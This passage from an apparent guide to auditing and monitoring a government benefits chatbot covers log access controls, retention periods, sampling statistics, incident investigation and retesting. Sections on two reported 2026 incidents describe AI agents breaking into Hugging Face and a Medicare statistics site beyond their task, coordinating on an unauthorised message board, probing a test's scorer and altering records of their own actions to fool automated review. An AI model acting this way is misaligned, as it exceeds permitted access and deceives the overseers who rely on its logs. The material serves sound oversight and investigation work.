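Every search of the trail should log the reader's name, the conversation opened and the case number that justified it. People who read conversations must not be able to edit these log entries. Internal audit can then look for views without a matching case, such as a caseworker opening her former husband's conversations. Bulk exports should require a second person's approval.

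The department should publish a short list of permitted uses for entries about staff, such as investigating complaints and security incidents, and rule out using them to rank performance. The log extraction in NARA's misuse scenario would fit such a list, because the security department had a reason to suspect one employee and extracted her log for a limited period. Managers who want to know how a drafting tool is working can see totals for a team.

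The supplier should have no standing access to the trail. Red-teamers shouldn't need it either, because a caseworker can rewrite a real complaint with invented details before it becomes a test.

### A retention table for the benefits assistant

The periods below are for a department that reviews housing support once a year, where claimants have three months to challenge a decision and most legal claims expire after six years. A department with other deadlines will need different periods.

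| Record | Keep for | Reason | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation text, tool results, account code and list of real names | 18 months | 12 months until the annual review, 3 to challenge the decision, 3 for the department to find and copy the conversation | The claimant; complaints investigators, one case at a time |
| Metadata without account codes | 3 years | Long enough to compare faults across several model versions and yearly benefit changes | Engineers and auditors |
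| Conversations copied into a complaint or appeal | 6 years after the case closes | The claimant or the department may still go to court | Staff on the case |
| Staff prompts and drafts behind a decision | As long as the decision file | They show what the model wrote and what the caseworker changed | Appeal reviewers |
| Other staff prompts | 90 days | Security staff have time to notice misuse, and longer storage would mostly add to surveillance | Security staff with a recorded reason |
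| Approvals, waivers, changes, system prompts and old guidance pages | Life of the system plus 6 years | Conversations and case files refer to them, and they contain little personal data | Auditors and investigators |
| Red-team results | Life of the system plus 6 years | They show what the department knew, and testers need them to repeat attacks | The red team and auditors; working attacks restricted further |
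| Log of access to the trail | 3 years | Misuse may come to light after the conversation itself has gone | Internal audit |

The 90-day period is for ordinary office tools. The six-month minimum applies to high-risk systems under the EU Act. A US agency can't adopt the table as it stands, because it needs an approved schedule for everything in it that counts as a federal record.

Automatic deletion needs an exception for records that someone has requested or that the department is investigating. The program should check a list of holds on these records before it destroys a key. If an investigator discovers after 17 months that version 6 of page 112 gave the wrong limit, she has a month to put a hold on every conversation that used it before the department loses the means of finding the people it misled.

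### How a claimant gets her record

A UK claimant has two legal routes to information about the assistant. Slaughter and May's *AI-generated DSARs* explains that the GDPR gives people access to their own personal data, while the Freedom of Information Act covers recorded information that public authorities hold. A claimant would use the GDPR to get her own conversation, and a journalist could use the Act to ask for the system prompt or the number of complaints. The department shouldn't expect a claimant to know the difference, and should treat "send me what your chatbot told me" as a valid request.

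Signed-in users could download their conversations from their accounts. For everyone else, the assistant can show a reference code at the end of the chat, because without one the department may be unable to tell whose conversation it was. Identity checks for transcript requests should be as strict as those for the claim itself. Otherwise, a former partner who can't get past the lookup tool might request the claimant's transcript instead.

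The claimant should get the whole conversation in plain text, with the date, the guidance passages behind each answer, anything the assistant looked up about her claim, and instructions for challenging a decision. The disputed reply alone is seldom enough, because its meaning may depend on what she said earlier. Training slides from the D.C. Office of Open Government (2026) cite a federal case in which the court similarly emphasised the context of a text message conversation over each message in isolation. If she pasted in a neighbour's letter, the department may need to remove the neighbour's details first.

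If an official used the model to help decide a claim, the claimant needs the transcript, the official's name or office, the draft the model produced, the changes the official made, and the reasons for the final decision. The department should be able to assemble these from the decision file without asking the official to remember.

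## Using the trail to monitor, investigate and retest

Claimants will have conversations that the red team did not think to test. In *AI-IRS*, a set of slides from the Japan AI Safety Institute, Nimura (2026) argues that evaluation has to continue after launch because a system's behaviour depends partly on real users, data and tools that nobody can fully specify beforehand. The benefits assistant's audit trail makes this possible, but only if someone reads it. Reading every conversation, at five minutes each, would take more than 400 full-time staff, so the department has to choose which ones to read.

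### Routine review

Reviewers should read some conversations at random. A random sample gives a fair estimate of how often the assistant fails, and it works well for common failures. If 2% of conversations contain a wrong answer, reviewers who read 200 a week have a 98% chance of seeing at least one. Rare failures are much harder to find this way. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, the number they must read to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

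n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

At 200 conversations a week, that takes 15 weeks. The failure happens about 40 times a day, so about 4,200 conversations would have gone wrong by then. Small groups of users also need their own samples. If 1% of conversations are in Polish, a weekly sample of 200 will include about two.

Reviewers can find rare failures faster by reading conversations flagged by signals such as a complaint, a filter alert, a tool error or a claimant asking the same question three times. Suppose these signals flag 400 conversations a day and catch half of the 40 failures. One flagged conversation in 20 then contains a failure, and reviewers need to read only 59 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But the signals miss cases where people believe a wrong answer and leave without complaining.

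Reviewers should therefore keep reading both marked conversations and a sample of the others, and report the results separately. Suppose they read 100 marked conversations and find 20 bad answers, then read 300 of the others and find 3. Pooling the two gives a failure rate of 5.75%, which is far too high because marked conversations make up only 1% of the total. Weighting each group's rate by its share of the total gives a better estimate of about 1.2% (0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 1%).

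#### Automated screening with human checks

An automated judge can read every conversation. Suppose it flags 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations, like the judge in the red-team example. On an average day it would flag 36 of the 40 failures and about 800 harmless conversations. Staff would need about 70 hours to check them all. If they checked a random 100 of the flagged conversations each day, they would find about four real failures a day. If they drew the 100 from the whole service instead, they would find one every ten days.

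The judge's misses are harder to find. In this example, it misses four failures a day among the more than 39,000 conversations it clears, and no sample of a practical size would reliably find them. The department can instead take 100 bad conversations from old complaints, rewrite them with invented details, and mix them into the screening queue each month. A drop from 92 caught in March to 70 in April would show that something has changed. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly lists, as an option for policymakers, checking the output of security staff's AI tools before and during deployment.

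### Investigating a failure

Suppose the claimant who complained in September was right. The earnings limit had risen from 210 to 230 a week on 1 June, but version 6 of page 112 still gave the old figure.

The investigator first has to preserve the evidence. She puts a hold on the conversation, saves the system settings and the old page, and asks the supplier the same day to keep its logs. If the fault is still harming people, the department should shut off the part responsible as soon as someone has saved its settings. Nimura recommends building systems so that staff can isolate one component and have people take over its work. In June, for example, the department could have removed page 112 and sent questions about earnings to its telephone line.

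Next she works out the time window. An editor published version 7 on 28 June, but the search program didn't load it until the night of 5 July, so the window is 35 days, a week longer than it would seem from the page's history. It covers about 1.4 million conversations. She also checks which model versions answered during that time. If the supplier switched models on 20 June, she should look at conversations from before and after the change, because the two models may have handled the page differently.

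To find the people affected, she searches for every conversation in which the assistant retrieved the relevant passage from version 6. Searching the replies for "210" would be quicker, but it would miss a man who asked whether 220 was too much and got the answer "yes". If the search finds 9,000 conversations, the most urgent are those with people who earned between 210 and 230, since the assistant may have told them they didn't qualify when they did. Others may have turned down extra hours to stay under the wrong limit.

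The old page explains the wrong figure, but the investigator also needs to know why the assistant kept using that page for five weeks. She can check the explanation by looking at replies from after 5 July. If some still gave 210 when the assistant had retrieved version 7, there is a second fault that replacing the page has not fixed.

The department should notify people without waiting to find the full cause. Once it knows the figure was wrong and who received it, it can write to those who had signed in, giving the correct limit, the dates and a way to have a decision reviewed. It can't write to people who used the chat anonymously, so it should put a notice on the chat and housing support pages and tell the staff who handle appeals.

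To fix the fault, the developers make the search program load each page as soon as an editor publishes it, and add a nightly comparison of the limits in the document store with the official table. The testers then add the claimant's question to the test set with invented details. They should also write versions for other benefits, because the next out-of-date figure will probably be a different one. Nimura also recommends recreating real incidents to test whether the system lets staff detect, contain and recover from them. The slides describe a concept and report no trials, but a department could try this with little effort by putting an old page in the copy of the assistant and timing how long the reviewers take to notice.

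### What records of 1,200 agents showed

Two cases from 2026 show how well this works with far more complicated records and with records held by someone else. Both involved agents that OpenAI ran internally, and neither was a government deployment.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an account by three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files agents had posted on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

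The researchers traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. They could identify which agents handed out work and follow the attack from day to day. They also concluded that the agents were trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal answers. The original records were essential because OpenAI had deactivated the main model after the incident, so the researchers could not question or rerun it.

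The first set of about 285 transcripts was less useful because OpenAI had selected it by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers questioned whether it was complete, OpenAI supplied a larger set, selected because an agent had used the message board. An investigator in a department should choose records the same way. Selecting every conversation that used page 112 gives a much better picture than selecting only those that already look harmful.

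METR also checked how much was missing from its transcripts. It drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that it had transcripts of the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but only a little over 90% of the activity itself, because many transcripts had gaps. A department could run the same check by drawing 100 claim lookups at random from the database's own log and looking for each in the audit trail. If all 100 are there, the share missing is probably below 3%.

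#### What stayed uncertain

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct them. They checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Some agents had also communicated in places outside the main records. A large share of the agents stopped at about the same moment early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why.

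In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had altered the record of some of their own commands or the results. All the cases the researchers found were small tests and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they expected an automated scorer to read the transcripts and hoped to fool it. A department that relies on automated screening of an agent could be fooled in the same way. A gateway between the assistant and its tools gives some protection, but the department should also compare the gateway's log with the log that each tool keeps, since an agent would then have to falsify both.

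The researchers relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. Their analysis agents produced more than a thousand pages. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one write-up did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The model doing the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the researchers.

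METR expects that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no team could have read the material by hand in six days. Departments will often face the same trade-off between speed and accuracy on a smaller scale. They should use a different model from the one under investigation, and have people read the original text behind any finding that could affect a claimant or a member of staff.

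The investigation's independence had limits. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information, although METR says no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also acknowledges that it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future when deciding how to draft the report. The Decoder reported in July that METR wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate how training and deployment had produced the worst of them. The August investigation didn't cover the role of training and deployment, so it explains what the agents did much better than how they came to behave that way.

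### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the agent to research spending on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. When the agent had trouble finding the figures, it gained access to non-public parts of the system. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records.

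Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, learned of this from OpenAI in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The delays had different causes and would have needed different remedies to shorten them.

| Delay | Length | What might have shortened it |
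|---|---|---|
| From the breach on 19 June to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by 12 August | Up to 54 days | Routine review of OpenAI's own logs |
| From that record to OpenAI's email on 10 September | At least 29 days | A duty to notify, with a deadline |
| From the email to Services Australia reading it | Almost 36 hours | A staffed contact for urgent reports |
| From the email to the prime minister's office and national cyber security officials hearing of it | Nine days | A rule on when to escalate |

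OpenAI's trail was good enough to reconstruct the breach two months later, but it could not help Services Australia until OpenAI searched it and shared the result. OpenAI found the incident only because it reviewed old runs after the Hugging Face attack. A duty to report known incidents would have affected the delay between discovering the breach and reporting it, but not the longer delay before discovery. To shorten both, the law would also have to require companies to search their trails for incidents.

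The email went to an address for tips from the public and described a "security vulnerability". In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. But Gibson reports that the company later listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have decided not to change its passwords. OpenAI had offered to provide the underlying records. Anyone who receives such a notice should ask for these records straight away and treat the sender's summary as provisional.

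OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timing and method of disclosure "inadequate" and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with time limits. It also criticised government agencies for designing their incident procedures for malicious attacks and being slow to consider the wider implications of this incident.

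The government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cyber security incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The law will need to define "rapidly" in hours or days and state whether the time runs from the incident or its discovery. This duty belongs in legislation because the notice terms in a department's contracts bind only its own suppliers, and the next agent to break into its website may belong to a company it has never dealt with.

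### Checking that agencies read their logs

An earlier audit, by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) in 2024, found weaknesses in how Services Australia managed cyber security incidents, and the agency agreed to 10 recommendations. Information Age reported that the auditors rated its arrangements "partly effective" and thought the agency poorly placed to keep services running after a major breach. The audit covered cyber security in general, so it doesn't establish whether the agency reviewed logs from AI systems. ANAO also cites figures in which 82% of one group of federal bodies rated themselves as having an incident response plan, but the audit's findings are a reason to doubt that having a plan means being ready to use it.

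An auditor can fairly easily test whether a department reviews its logs. For the benefits assistant, she could ask how many conversations people read last month, how they chose them, what they found and what the department changed as a result. She should then pick a known failure from the complaints file and check whether the reviewers spotted it before the claimant did. If the department has 18 months of perfect logs but no record that anyone opened them, it is not monitoring the assistant.

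### When to test again

Routine review finds failures that are already happening. Some events make new failures likely enough that the department should test the model without waiting for reviewers to find a problem.

| Event | How the department learns of it | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Supplier's notice, or a new version number in the trail | All stored attacks, new attacks written for the new version, and a sample of ordinary questions |
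| New tool or wider permissions | The department's own change record | New scenarios for each action the tool allows, including attempts to use it on the wrong person's claim |
| New documents | Version history of the document store | Questions about the changed rules; hidden instructions if the pages come from a new outside source |
| New users | A decision to open the service to another group or language | Matched conversations with the new group, written by people who belong to it |
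| Incident | Complaints, alerts, reviewers or a notice from the supplier | The incident itself, variations on it, and the department's response |
| Newly published attack | Security bulletins, national institutes or other departments | The attack on the copy of the assistant, adapted to its own filters and tools |

A department should match the amount of retesting to the change, because it can't run a four-month exercise every time an editor corrects a page. The change to page 112 needs a few automated questions, which take minutes. Giving the assistant the power to close claims needs a new exercise with a full team and a new decision by the head of housing support. For cases in between, the department should decide in advance which changes trigger a retest. It might, for example, require a week of testing when more than 5% of the guidance changes in a month, or when pages start coming from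 a new source.

When someone publishes an attack, the department can also search the trail to see whether anyone has already tried it. If the search finds a successful attempt, what began as a precaution becomes an incident to handle. Finding no matches is only mildly reassuring, since an attacker may have worded the attack differently.

A supplier may alter a filter or move the model to different hardware without warning or a new version number. To catch such changes, the department can ask the live assistant the same 200 questions every night, labelled so that they are left out of the usage figures. If the assistant normally gets four wrong, it would get 12 or more wrong by chance on fewer than one night in 1,000, so chance is an unlikely explanation for a night with 12 errors. A slow decline is harder to see night to night, so someone should also compare each month's results with those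 from the month of the last full red-team exercise.

Small changes can also add up. Forty corrected pages, two new filters and a revised system prompt may each pass a quick test but together produce an assistant quite different from the one the red team attacked. The department should therefore run a full exercise before it renews an expiring approval, perhaps once a year for the benefits assistant, even if no single event has required one.
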